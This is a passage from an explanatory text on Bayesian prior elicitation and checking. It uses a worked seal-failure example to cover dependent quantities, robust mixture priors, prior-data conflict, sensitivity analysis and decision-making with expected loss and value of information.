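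Their example also shows how a flat prior can distort an expert's opinion, which is a common problem. The expert's opinion about the median survival time centres on 0.73, and the model's parameter is a rate, equal to 0.69 divided by that time. A seemingly neutral flat prior on the rate from 0.001 to 10 favours short median times, with half its probability on times below 0.14 and only 7 per cent on times above 1. Uncorrected, it would pull the expert's central estimate down from 0.73 to 0.58 before any data arrived. Cooney and White either cancel this effect in the calculation or put the flat prior on the median time instead.

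### Quantities that depend on each other

The company tests seals on a rig but wants to know how often they will fail in service, so it has two unknown failure rates. If the analyst gives them independent priors, the rig test cannot change beliefs about the service rate. If the analyst assumes they are equal, the test changes those beliefs too much. Werner, Bedford and colleagues (2017), in *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling*, define two quantities as independent for a person if learning about one would not change that person's beliefs about the other. Dependence therefore reflects what an expert knows, and two experts can reasonably disagree about it.

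One approach is to ask conditional questions, such as "If 20 per cent failed on the rig, what would you expect in service?" Holzhauer, Hampson and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting judgements about dependent quantities of interest*, used this approach for fevipiprant, an asthma drug that Novartis was testing. Earlier trials had measured the drug's effect on certain white blood cells in patients' sputum, but the final trials would judge it mainly on severe asthma attacks. The researchers used the earlier data to derive a distribution for the effect on the cells. The experts then gave a full distribution for the effect on attacks, supposing that the effect on the cells equalled its median. They also gave the median effect on attacks supposing that the effect on the cells equalled its 5th percentile, either quartile or its 95th percentile. The researchers linked the two effects with a curve through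 these medians, then simulated both effects to get a distribution for the effect on attacks.

Success also required an improvement in lung function, and neither effect naturally comes before the other. For this pair the experts gave a concordance probability, which is the chance that both quantities fall on the same side of their medians. The analyst converts this into a correlation and uses a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into one joint distribution without altering any of them. For a copula based on the normal distribution, a concordance probability p gives the correlation

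r = sin(π(p − 0.5))

*Multivariate normal copula*, a guide to the SHELF software, gives an example with a concordance probability of p = 0.8, which corresponds to a correlation of r = 0.81. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of a large enough effect on each of two outcomes. The chance that it succeeds on both is 0.25 if the effects are independent and 0.40 if p = 0.8, so ignoring the dependence would make the drug look much less promising.

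Holzhauer and colleagues report that the experts' judgements, made before the final trials ended, agreed well with the results. This is encouraging, but the study covered one drug, and most of the researchers worked for its maker.

Pairwise judgements become awkward as the number of quantities grows. In the SHELF guide's example, an expert gives concordance probabilities of 0.8 for quantities 1 and 2, 0.7 for 1 and 3, and 0.1 for 2 and 3. These are inconsistent, because the first two require the third to lie between 0.5 and 0.9. The guide advises against the method for more than three quantities. Hosack (2023), in *Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions*, handles more by asking for conditional medians and linking the quantities in a chain of pairs. In Hosack's case study, the dependence added substantial information to the prior. But Werner and colleagues found little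 guidance on how best to ask questions about dependence, and people tend to see correlations that do not exist.

### Splitting a large judgement into small ones

Experts often find causes easier to discuss than correlations. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a table giving the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. The analyst can ask about each table separately. The difficulty is the size of the tables. An effect with s states, whose causes have s₁, s₂, …, sₙ states, needs

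s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ × (s − 1)

probabilities. If a seal's failure depends on whether the pressure was high, the pump ran dry and the fitter damaged the seal, the table needs eight. With ten such causes it needs 1,024.

A "noisy OR" reduces the number of probabilities the engineer must supply by assuming that each cause acts separately. Suppose that in a year high pressure alone would make a seal fail with probability 0.05, dry running with 0.20 and a bad fitting with 0.10. With all three present, the seal survives only if none of them makes it fail, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.32. The engineer supplies three numbers instead of eight, but the model cannot represent a badly fitted seal that fails only under high pressure.

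Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, measured how much accuracy such shortcuts lose. They took a table giving the probability of anxiety for 24 combinations of four factors from a published network on heart disease. The network was estimated from 205,087 health records, so they could treat the table as the truth.

| Shortcut | Probabilities needed | Average error in each of the 24 probabilities |
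|---|---|---|
| Drop the least useful factor | 12 | 0.027 |
| Merge two factors by a yes-or-no rule | 8 | 0.021 |
| Merge all four by a yes-or-no rule | 2 | 0.053 |
| Let each factor act separately | 9 | 0.023 |
| Let groups of factors act separately | 14 | 0.015 |

Merging two factors seems the best trade-off here, since it needs only a third of the numbers. A computer tuned the numbers against the true table, so these errors are the smallest each shortcut could achieve, and experts would do worse. Anxiety was also rare in many of the combinations, so an error of 0.02 could be large relative to the true probability. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk networks, of which 18 relied on expert judgement alone and 41 combined it with data. When some data are available, the analyst can give each row of a table a Dirichlet prior and add the observed counts.

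Hierarchical models instead divide the judgement by level. If seals come in batches, each batch has its own failure probability, and the model treats these probabilities as draws from a shared distribution. The engineer then answers two easier questions, how often seals fail in a typical batch and how much batches differ. Suppose the log odds of failure vary between batches with standard deviation τ, and the company has tested J past batches so heavily that it knows their failure rates almost exactly. If the company started with a flat prior on the typical batch, the variance of its opinion about a new batch's log odds is still τ²(1 + 1/J), and testing more seals from the same batches would not reduce it.

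Trial statisticians build priors from past trials in this way and call them meta-analytic-predictive priors. In an example from Penn, three past control groups give a prior for the response rate in the next one, centred on about 0.30 with a 95 per cent range from 0.18 to 0.45.

### Limiting the prior's influence

The company might find the engineer's experience relevant but be wary of giving it full weight. A power prior discounts past data by raising their likelihood to a power δ between 0 and 1. Suppose the company has records of 100 seals of an earlier design, of which 10 failed. With δ = 0.2, each old seal counts as a fifth of a new one, and a flat prior becomes Beta(1+2, 1+18), or Beta(3,19). Three failures in ten new seals then give a posterior mean of 0.19, compared with 0.125 if the old seals had counted in full. The discount stays the same however badly the old records fit the new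 results, so six failures in ten would raise the mean only to 0.28.

A robust mixture reacts to the data. The analyst keeps the engineer's prior but gives some weight to a vague alternative in case the engineer's experience does not apply:

p(θ) = 0.8 × Beta(2,18) + 0.2 × Beta(1,1)

Each component updates by the usual addition. The weights update as well, according to how probable each component had made the observed data. If f_E and f_V are the probabilities of the data under the engineer's component and the vague one, the engineer's new weight is

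0.8 f_E / (0.8 f_E + 0.2 f_V)

Before the test, the flat component makes every number of failures from 0 to 10 equally probable, so f_V is always 1/11, or 0.091. The engineer's component makes three failures in ten almost as probable, at 0.069, so its new weight is 0.0553/(0.0553 + 0.0182), or 0.75. But the engineer's component gives six failures a probability of only 0.0021, about a fortieth of 0.091, so its weight falls to 0.08.

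| Failures in ten | Probability under Beta(2,18) | Probability under the flat prior | Engineer's new weight | Posterior mean, engineer's prior alone | Posterior mean, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.091 | 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.208 |
| 4 | 0.025 | 0.091 | 0.53 | 0.200 | 0.303 |
| 6 | 0.0021 | 0.091 | 0.08 | 0.267 | 0.557 |

The mixture hardly changes the answer when the test results agree with the engineer's opinion, but it gives that opinion little weight when they do not. After the three observed failures, the probability that the new seal is better than the old one is 0.58, compared with 0.72 under the engineer's prior alone.

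According to *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026), the weight is the prior probability that the outside information is related to the quantity of interest. Here the company assumes a one-in-five chance that the engineer's experience is irrelevant and that, if it is, a failure probability of 0.90 is as plausible as one of 0.10. This raises the prior probability that the new seal is worse than the old one from 0.08 to 0.23. The engineer did not give the higher figure, so someone should check that the company believes it.

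Making the vague component even vaguer can remove the protection. Beta(0.01, 0.01) carries only as much information as a fiftieth of a seal, but it puts most of its probability on nearly all the seals surviving or nearly all failing. It gives six failures in ten a probability of 0.0021, the same as the engineer's component, so the engineer's weight would stay at 0.80. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues (2025) show in *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* that the problem comes from fixing the weight without taking the vague component into account.

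For trials with normally distributed outcomes, they suggest asking clinicians what result would make them think the past data are as likely to apply as not, then calculating the weight from the answer. The same question suits the engineer. With a flat component and a weight of 0.8, that result is about four failures in ten. If the engineer says three, the weight should be 0.57.

Even a well-chosen mixture can raise the false-alarm rate. Ratta and colleagues simulated a trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls, adding past control data equivalent to 100 patients with a weight of 0.5. When past and present controls matched, the chance of detecting a real effect rose from 60 to 80 per cent. When they differed enough to mislead but too little for the mixture to discard the past data, the false-alarm rate reached 17 per cent instead of the intended 5.

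### When a full distribution is too much to ask

A model with hundreds of unknowns needs a joint distribution that no expert could supply honestly. The Bayes linear methods that Goldstein defends need only means, variances and covariances. If X is the unknown quantity and D is the data, the adjusted expectation of X is

E_D(X) = E(X) + Cov(X, D) Var(D)⁻¹ (D − E(D))

The formula starts from the prior mean and corrects it in proportion to how surprising the data are. For the seals, X is the failure probability and D is the number of failures in ten. The engineer's opinions imply a mean of 0.10 for X and 1 for D, a variance of 1.286 for D, and a covariance of 0.0429. With three failures, the adjusted expectation is

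0.10 + (0.0429/1.286) × (3 − 1) = 0.167

This is exactly the Bayesian answer, because with a Beta prior the posterior mean is linear in the number of failures. With the robust mixture it is not linear, because the posterior relies on the engineer's judgement after three failures but not after six. The same formula applied to the mixture's means, variances and covariance gives 0.278 after three failures, whereas the full calculation gives 0.208.

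The method also gives less information about the remaining uncertainty. Its adjusted variance for the seals is 0.0029, two thirds of the prior variance, whatever the test result. The full posterior variance after three failures is 0.0045, slightly more than before the test, because the result was surprising. The method also doesn't give the probability that the new seal is worse than the old one, because a mean of 0.167 and a variance of 0.0029 are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.72. A company that needs this probability has to ask for more judgements. Goldstein advises specifying full distributions where this is natural and worth the effort, and otherwise using the simpler analysis.

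### Opinions about places

Expert knowledge of places rarely comes in the same form as the data. An ecologist may know how common a species is in each valley, while surveyors record it at scattered points. Figueira, Conesa and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Expert Knowledge and Recursive Bayesian Inference*, treat the ecologist's figures as extra observations of the same underlying abundance surface. The model averages the surface over each valley and compares the result with the ecologist's figure. It also estimates an error term and a scaling factor, which should be close to 1 if the ecologist agrees with the survey. With several experts, the model can include correlated errors, so that a misconception they share doesn't count as independent evidence.

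In a simulated example with few observations and two experts, adding the experts' answers improved the estimated surface. However, the researchers generated those answers from the surface they were trying to recover, so the example tests the calculation but not the judgement of real ecologists.

Figueira and colleagues also avoid repeating the whole analysis when new data arrive. Their recursive method uses each posterior as the prior for the next batch, as in the seal example, but for a surface with many linked unknowns. It keeps the relations between locations, which would be lost if the analyst passed on only a mean and variance for each one. In a simulation with 300 locations at 60 times, analysing the data in three batches gave almost the same answer as analysing them all at once. The method uses the first batch to choose which values of the model's variances to try, so it can explore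 the wrong range if later data support different values. It also leaves a small approximation error that the analyst can estimate but not remove.

### Counting evidence twice

The facilitator kept the test results out of the engineer's evidence to avoid counting them twice. If the engineer had known the results and given Beta(5,25) as a prior, adding them again would have produced Beta(8,32), which is equivalent to evidence from 40 seals when there was only enough for 30. The mean would have been 0.20 instead of 0.167, and the probability that the new seal is better would have been 0.53 instead of 0.72.

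Double counting is harder to spot when the same evidence enters the analysis in more than one way. A past trial may appear both in the file that the experts read and in the meta-analysis used to build the prior. An ecologist who supplies "extra observations" may have formed those opinions from the survey that the model already includes. The analyst can prevent double counting by listing every source and deciding, before the elicitation, whether it belongs to the prior or the likelihood.

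Analysts can also use the data to help set the prior. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes a mixture prior whose vague component gets the smallest weight that stops the prior from conflicting with the observed data. The analyst then updates that prior with the same data. Nobody has to choose the weight, but it is no longer a judgement made before seeing the results, and the posterior does not account for the data having been used to set it.

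Another mistake is to treat a prediction as an opinion about the parameter. If an engineer says between zero and three of ten seals will fail, an analyst might conclude that θ lies between 0 and 0.30. But even an engineer who was certain that θ was 0.10 would expect zero to three failures 99 per cent of the time, so the analyst's prior would be much vaguer than the engineer's opinion.

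## Checking a prior against the data and against other priors

Readers of the company's analysis will want to know whether Beta(2,18) was a reasonable prior and how much of the answer came from it. The analyst can check the prior before the test by working out what data it implies, and after the test by comparing those data with the actual results. To find out how much the answer depends on the prior, the analyst has to do a separate calculation with other people's priors.

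### Simulating data before the test

In a prior predictive check, the analyst draws a value of θ from the prior, simulates a test with it and repeats this thousands of times. The expert then says whether the simulated results look possible. For a single failure probability, this adds little to the facilitator's read-back, but it is more useful in larger models, where it is hard to see what several priors imply together.

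Suppose an analyst tries to be neutral by giving the log odds of failure a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In about 65 per cent of the simulations, either fewer than one seal in 100 fails or more than 99 in 100 do. An engineer would immediately reject this prior. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the share of such simulations falls to 0.2 per cent. In *Visualization in Bayesian workflow*, Gabry, Simpson and colleagues (2017) give an example from air pollution in which vague priors produced impossible data, and they recommend showing the expert a "flip book" of simulated datasets. Mikkola and colleagues advise against extremely flat priors in general.

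*Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (2025) suggests comparing the simulations with reference values drawn from knowledge of the field. For the seals, the analyst could count how often the simulations exceed the worst failure rate the factory has recorded. *Principled Bayesian Workflow* describes a repeated process in which each surprising simulation leads the expert to mention something new and the analyst revises the model. Revision is harmless at this stage because there are no data to fit.

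A strange simulation does not show which prior to change, a problem that *PriorWeaver* identifies in existing tools. In its laboratory study, 17 analysts new to Bayesian methods found the feedback easier to act on when they built an imaginary dataset than when they set the priors directly. This is mostly evidence about how the tool felt to use, not about whether the priors were accurate.

The expert should also know that the simulations describe different possible factories. A comment on *Answering two questions, one about Bayesian post-selection inference* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, illustrates this with a trick coin that has the same face on both sides. Someone who doesn't know which face it is should give heads a probability of one half, even though the coin will land heads either always or never.

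### Comparing the prior with the results

After the test, the analyst can check how surprising the result was under the prior predictive distribution. George Box proposed this check in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980), and Evans and Moshonov refined it in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict* (2006). They add up the prior predictive probabilities of every result no more probable than the observed one. A very small total indicates prior-data conflict. In one of their examples, with a Beta(5,20) prior and ten trials, nine successes gave a total of 0.0001 and one success gave 0.74.

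Under the engineer's prior, larger numbers of failures are less probable, so the total is the chance of at least as many failures as occurred. It is 0.10 for three failures, 0.036 for four, 0.011 for five and 0.003 for six. Penn's software also expresses these figures as coin tosses: three failures are about as surprising as three heads in a row, and six are more surprising than eight heads in a row. The software's default normal approximation would give 0.21 for three failures, so the exact option is better for small tests.

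A design with θ at 0.15 or 0.20 will often produce three failures in ten by luck, and the prior predictive distribution allows for that. Comparing the observed failure rate directly with the prior may seem simpler, but it ignores this variation. The engineer gave only a 1 per cent probability to θ being above 0.30, so the direct comparison makes three failures in ten look too alarming.

Evans and Moshonov use only the number of failures because, given that number, the prior doesn't affect which seals failed. Suppose four of the ten seals came from one carton, and all three failures were among those four. If the seals fail independently at the same rate, the chance that three failures would all be from that carton is one in 30, whatever the prior. This result would cast doubt on the likelihood, and Evans and Moshonov want the analyst to settle such doubts before checking the prior.

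Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, instead measure how far the posterior is from the prior and check whether a distance that large was improbable under the prior. For three or six failures, this gives the same figures as before. In a model with several levels, such as batches and seals within batches, the method can test each level's prior separately.

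Posterior predictive checks are more common, according to *Detecting Conflicts in Evidence Synthesis Models Using Score Discrepancies* (2025), but they are a weak test of the prior because the data have already shifted the predictions. If six seals had failed, the probability of six or more failures in another ten would be about 0.05 under the engineer's posterior, compared with 0.003 under the prior.

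All these checks use the probabilities of results that did not happen, which was Lindley's complaint about error rates. They therefore depend on the sampling plan. Under a flat prior, no number of failures in a fixed number of tests can produce a conflict. But if the company had tested seals until one failed, and that was the hundredth, Evans and Moshonov's formula would give 0.01, although the posterior would be the same as for one failure in a planned 100 tests. Box (1982) accepted mixing Bayesian and frequentist methods. He argued in *Ecumenism in Statistics* that science alternates between estimation, which Bayes' rule handles completely, and criticism, which needs a frequentist justification.

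Some subjectivists see no need to check a prior that honestly states someone's belief, because that person need not abandon the belief if it conflicts with the data. Evans and Moshonov reply that knowing about the conflict is still useful, especially for other people who will rely on the analysis.

### What to do about a surprising result

With three failures, the company can go ahead with the update, because a result this surprising would occur in about one test in ten even if the engineer's prior were exactly right. But passing the check is weak evidence for the prior. If θ were 0.30, a test of ten seals would produce three or fewer failures 65 per cent of the time, and the prior would then pass at the usual threshold of 0.05.

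With six failures, the company should do more than report the posterior mean of 0.267. Someone should inspect the rig, the failed seals and how they were fitted, and the engineer should explain the evidence behind the low estimate.

The check cannot show whether the prior or the data is at fault. Nott and colleagues distinguish a wrong likelihood, where no value of the parameter fits the data, from a conflict, where some values fit but are very improbable under the prior. Six failures in ten fit a θ of 0.60 perfectly, so the count alone cannot tell a bad design from a rig that ran too hot. The failures might also be bad luck, since one test in 380 would produce six or more if the engineer's prior were right. Sometimes the prior deserves more trust than the data. For example, when Harry predicted nine coin flips out of ten, most people would have suspected the experiment.

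Evans and Moshonov recommend collecting more data, because the prior eventually stops mattering. They give a formula for how much is enough, based on the most probable value of θ under the posterior. With the engineer's prior, this value differs from the observed failure rate by at most 18/(18 + n) after n tests, so testing 342 seals would guarantee a difference of at most 0.05. The check can therefore still show a conflict after the conflict has stopped mattering. With 300 failures in 1,000 tests, it gives only about 0.01, although the engineer and the colleague with the flat prior would by then almost agree. More data would help only if the test is sound, because a faulty rig would keep producing misleading failures.

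### Trying other priors

Nott and colleagues say that a conclusion can be expected to hold under different priors only when the prior and the data do not conflict. Even without a conflict, the conclusion can depend on the prior. In the seal example, three failures in ten are compatible with the engineer's prior, but a flat prior would reverse the conclusion about which seal is better.

Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with a range of priors. *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials* (Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar, 1994) is the usual source for including a sceptical prior, centred on the new treatment being no better, and an enthusiastic one, centred on a worthwhile benefit. Spiegelhalter calls such a set a "community" of priors in *Incorporating Bayesian Ideas Into Health Care Evaluation*. For the seals, a sceptic might centre the prior for θ on the old seal's 0.20 and an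 enthusiast on 0.05. The first four priors below each carry as much weight as data on 20 seals.

| Prior | Prior mean | Posterior mean after 3 failures in 10 | Probability that the new seal is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast, Beta(1,19) | 0.05 | 0.133 | 0.86 |
| Engineer, Beta(2,18) | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.72 |
| Sceptic, Beta(4,16) | 0.20 | 0.233 | 0.36 |
| Mechanic, Beta(6,14) | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.11 |
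| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.16 |

The conclusion changes where the probability in the last column crosses one half. For priors worth 20 seals, that is at a prior mean of about 0.16. So the company can ask whether the engineer's reasons justify a mean below 0.16, which is easier to answer than whether Beta(2,18) is correct. The analyst can also vary the strength of the prior, which affects the decision. The enthusiast's prior deserves less attention than the others, because three or more failures had a probability of only 0.03 under it and the data therefore cast doubt on it.

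*Awake Prone Positioning in Patients With COVID-19 Respiratory Failure*, a randomised trial of having conscious patients lie face down, used five priors for the treatment's effect on the odds of a bad outcome. One was vague. Two were sceptical and centred on no effect. One of these put 95 per cent of its probability between half and double the odds, and the other between about two thirds and one and a half times the odds. The remaining two were optimistic and centred on halving the odds, with a 15 per cent probability of harm in one and 5 per cent in the other. A sceptical prior can also be centred on harm. For early treatment with blood thinners, *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* centred one on an extra 1 per cent risk of bleeding in the skull, because clinicians had worried about this before the trial.

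An analysis may be sensitive to the prior for one question but not for another. *Bayesian Re-analysis of Two-Year Outcomes* uses four priors to assess platelet-rich plasma injections for torn Achilles tendons. The probability of any benefit ranged from 0.30 under a pessimistic prior to 0.50 under an optimistic one, but the probability of a benefit large enough to matter to patients was below one in 5,000 under all four.

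Whether a change of prior changes the conclusion also depends on the threshold for the decision. In Penn's invented cancer trial, 18 of 40 patients respond, and the probability that the true response rate exceeds 30 per cent ranges from 0.71 to 1 over a grid of priors. Penn concludes that the result never reverses, which is true if the threshold is one half. If a regulator required 0.95, the drug would pass under some of those priors and fail under others. The sceptical prior conflicts mildly with the data, with a figure of 0.026, but Penn does not consider this a fault, because that prior is there to test the conclusion, not to express what the experts believed.

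### How much real experts differ

In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) measured how much the choice of expert changes the conclusions of psychology experiments. They used the roulette method to ask six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam how large a small-to-medium effect in their field would be. They then reanalysed 1,710 published tests with each expert's prior.

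They measured this with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect of the size the expert expects than if there is none. For most pairs of experts, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 per cent of tests. One social psychologist, who expected effects close to zero, agreed with some colleagues in only 77.5 per cent of the correlation tests. Agreement was lower on whether the evidence was strong, meaning a Bayes factor above 10 or below one tenth. Several pairs agreed in 80 per cent of tests or fewer, and the lowest figure, again involving the social psychologist, was 47 per cent. But no test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

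Large differences in the Bayes factor often made little practical difference. For a correlation of 0.3 in 260 people, two experts' priors gave Bayes factors of 110,157 and 60,436. Either Bayes factor would make someone who started with even odds practically certain of an effect.

The study probably understates how much experts disagree in practice, because Stefan and colleagues asked about effects in general and told the experts to assume that the effect existed and was positive. The engineer and the mechanic, by contrast, disagree about a particular seal, including whether it is better than the old one. However, Bayes factors are a demanding test because, unlike a posterior for θ, they stay sensitive to the prior however much data arrives.

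### Changing the prior after seeing the data

An analyst who tries all five priors in the seal table and reports only one can choose among probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.86. Revising a prior after seeing the data can mislead even when the revision is honest. If six seals had failed and the engineer then decided that Beta(4,6) was closer to their original belief, using that prior would count the failures twice and hide the conflict between the first prior and the data.

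Evans and Moshonov say that modifying the prior just to avoid a conflict is "hard to justify scientifically". Making the prior very wide is no solution either, because *On one-sample Bayesian tests for the mean* (2019) warns that this introduces bias. In a test of whether a quantity equals a particular value, a wide enough prior for the alternative will make almost any data seem to favour that value.

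*Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) is more permissive. It says that continuing with a conflicting prior would seem wrong unless the analyst is certain that the data will overwhelm it, and suggests replacing it with one that is weaker relative to the original. For the seals, this could mean keeping the mean at 0.10 but cutting the effective sample size from 20 to 5. Six or more failures would then have a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.003, and six failures would give a posterior mean of 0.43 instead of 0.27. The weaker prior reduces the conflict but changes the posterior mean a lot, so the analyst needs to report both versions.

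A change to the prior is easiest to defend if the analyst would have made it whatever the test had shown. If the engineer was thinking of bursts but the rig counted leaks, the prior describes the wrong quantity and needs correcting even if no seal failed. The analyst can also use new evidence from outside the test, such as service records that arrived late, or follow a rule chosen beforehand, such as a robust mixture.

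In the 2024 post, Gelman is less worried about revision as part of a longer investigation. He thinks the statistical correction for having chosen among models would be small in his own work, and that new data and outside validation matter more. For bad research, he recommends modelling all the results together instead of selecting the striking ones and correcting them afterwards. But Richard Artner, whose letter prompted the post, had not seen any research on how much replacing priors and models along the way harms later predictions. The company can avoid the problem by using the ten seals to revise the prior and a fresh batch to test it.

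### What to report

*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a review for health technology assessment, says that a prior must have an explicit evidential basis to be taken seriously. It also describes a Bayesian analysis as a transformation from initial to final opinion, not as a source of a single correct answer. Regulators increasingly ask for this kind of documentation. To audit the seal analysis, a reader would need:

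- the exact definition of a failure and the wording of the questions;
- who the experts were, what interests they declared and what evidence they had read;
- each expert's answers, the fitted distributions, any changes after the read-back, and the pooling method and weights;
- the date on which the company fixed the prior, and its effective sample size;
- the likelihood, the reasons for choosing it and the sampling plan;
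- the raw results, including which carton each seal came from;
- the prior predictive distribution and where the results fell in it;
- the posterior under every prior the analyst tried, and the point where the conclusion turns;
- any change made after the test, the reason for it and the answer without it;
- the code, if the calculation needed simulation.

The raw results are the most useful item for a reader who disagrees with the engineer, because that reader can update their own Beta prior with the three failures in ten seals.

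## From probabilities to a decision

The company has 100 pumps and must fit them with either the old seal or the new one for the coming year. Each failure costs 10,000 in repairs and lost production. Since nobody knows θ, the company can compare the two choices by their expected loss, which averages the loss from an action over the posterior:

expected loss = ∫ L(action, θ) p(θ | data) dθ

For the new seals, the loss is 100 × 10,000 × θ. Because this is proportional to θ, the expected loss depends only on the posterior mean of θ. The old seals should fail 20 times, at a cost of 200,000.

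| Prior | Posterior mean after 3 failures in 10 | Expected loss with new seals | Compared with old seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer's, Beta(2,18) | 0.167 | 166,700 | saves 33,300 |
| Flat, Beta(1,1) | 0.333 | 333,300 | costs 133,300 more |

The engineer would adopt the new seal and the colleague with the flat prior would keep the old one. To find where the choice turns, suppose the prior mean is 0.10 and the prior is worth n seals. The new seal wins if

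(0.10n + 3) / (n + 10) < 0.20

which requires n to be greater than 10. The company therefore doesn't have to settle whether the engineer's opinion is worth exactly 20 seals, only whether it is worth more than the ten on the rig.

If the prior carries as much weight as data from 20 seals, the new seal costs less on average only when the prior mean is below 0.15. This threshold is slightly lower than 0.16, the prior mean at which the new seal is as likely as not to be better, because that probability does not reflect how much better or worse the seal might be. With a prior mean of 0.155, for example, the new seal would probably be better but would cost more on average.

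### Keeping beliefs and values apart

The engineer supplies the distribution for θ, and the manager supplies the 10,000 and any other costs. If each new seal cost 400 more than an old one, the extra 40,000 would outweigh the expected saving, but the engineer's opinion of θ would not change.

The manager's values may also differ from the sums of money involved. Decision theorists express these values as utilities, and Lindley explains how to measure them. The best outcome, no failures, has a utility of 1, and the worst, 100 failures, has a utility of 0. If only money mattered, a bill of 200,000 would have a utility of 0.8. But a small company that would go bankrupt if it had to pay a million might prefer to pay the 200,000 unless a gamble between the best and worst outcomes gave it at least a 0.95 chance of the best. For that company, the bill has a utility of 0.95. The company needs the whole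 posterior, not only its mean, to make its choice.

An observer cannot work out a coherent person's probabilities and utilities separately from their actions, because the best action depends only on the two multiplied together. Lindley still wants to keep them apart so that other people can use one without the other. For example, an executive flying to an important meeting may accept the published accident rate but value the trip more than most passengers do. An elderly passenger at risk of circulation problems may need a different probability of harm. Lindley would also like juries to state a probability of guilt, which the judge would then combine with society's view of each possible sentence.

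### Why "erring on the side of safety" goes wrong

An engineer who fears blame might raise the failure estimate for the new seal without saying so. If the engineer gives Beta(3,17), with a mean of 0.15, instead of Beta(2,18), the posterior mean becomes 6/30, or 0.20, and the expected saving of 33,300 disappears. If the engineer raises the estimate any further, the company keeps the old seal, even though the engineer believes it is more likely to fail. The manager cannot correct for this without knowing how much caution the engineer added, and may add more caution.

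In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser made this argument about American regulators, who estimated cancer risks by choosing a cautious assumption at each step. The overstatements multiply, so if a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high. The exaggeration also varies between substances. If substance A is twice as dangerous as B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look more dangerous and regulators may restrict the wrong one.

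Their other example is a choice between two chemicals. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 in 10,000 people for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it causes cancer in 1 in 1,000 people. Many people would feel safer with A, although B's overall risk is 1 in 20,000, half that of A. Disliking risk is no reason to choose A, because the possible outcomes are the same for both chemicals and only the probability of cancer differs.

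Nichols and Zeckhauser accept that people may dread cancer more than other causes of death. They would give each cancer death more weight when choosing a policy, without changing the estimate of the risk. They advise scientists to report each plausible estimate with its probability, so that policymakers can use the average.

Adam Finkel, in Resources' *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, warned against hasty changes to risk assessment and wanted to preserve both good science and prudence. A cautious estimate may also be the only protection if policymakers ignore uncertainty. But a Mercatus Center (2012) paper found that the line between assessing and managing risks was "increasingly blurred", with policy choices hidden inside supposedly scientific estimates.

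### Lopsided losses

The loss function should reflect that some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose a regulator would shut the plant if the new seal's true failure probability were above 0.30. The engineer's posterior gives this a probability of 0.038, so the company should keep the old seal if a shutdown would cost more than about 880,000. That figure depends on the tail of the fitted curve, which the engineer's quartiles did not determine.

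When there are only two possible states, the losses determine a threshold probability for acting. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, considers a doctor choosing between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively, where treatment makes the disease milder but does not prevent it. If treating a healthy patient causes harm *a* and failing to treat an ill one causes harm *b*, the doctor should treat when the probability of illness exceeds *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *b* is nine times *a*, the threshold is 0.10, and the doctor only needs to know whether the probability of illness is above or below it.

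Manski contrasts this with the usual hypothesis test, which allows a 5 per cent chance of wrongly preferring a new treatment and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a good one, regardless of how much harm either mistake would do. This can give strange results. Even if none of the ten seals had failed, a one-sided test at 5 per cent would not have favoured the new design, because ten seals as bad as the old ones would all survive 11 per cent of the time.

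A decision maker's own losses can also be lopsided. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with rejecting a useful one, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Stating the loss function explicitly makes it easier to ask whose losses it represents.

### What knowing the answer would be worth

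Under the engineer's posterior, there is still a 0.28 probability that the new seal is worse than the old one. If someone could reveal θ before the company chose, it would keep the old seals in those cases and avoid the extra failures. Averaged over the posterior, this is worth about 14,500. Rothery, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Value of Information Analytical Methods*, define this expected value of perfect information as

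E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

where U(d, θ) is the utility of decision d if the truth is θ, and each maximum is over the available decisions. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning θ, and the second is the best average result of choosing now.

For complicated models, the analyst can estimate both terms by simulation. For the seals, a computer would draw 10,000 values of θ from Beta(5,25) and calculate each seal's cost for every draw. Choosing the cheaper seal for each draw gives an average cost of about 152,200, while choosing the new seal every time gives about 166,700. The difference is the value of perfect information.

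No test can be worth more than 14,500 for the coming year's decision, so if every useful test costs more than that, the company should choose now. The limit depends on the posterior. For the colleague with the flat prior, who would keep the old seal, perfect information is worth about 8,000.

### How much more to test

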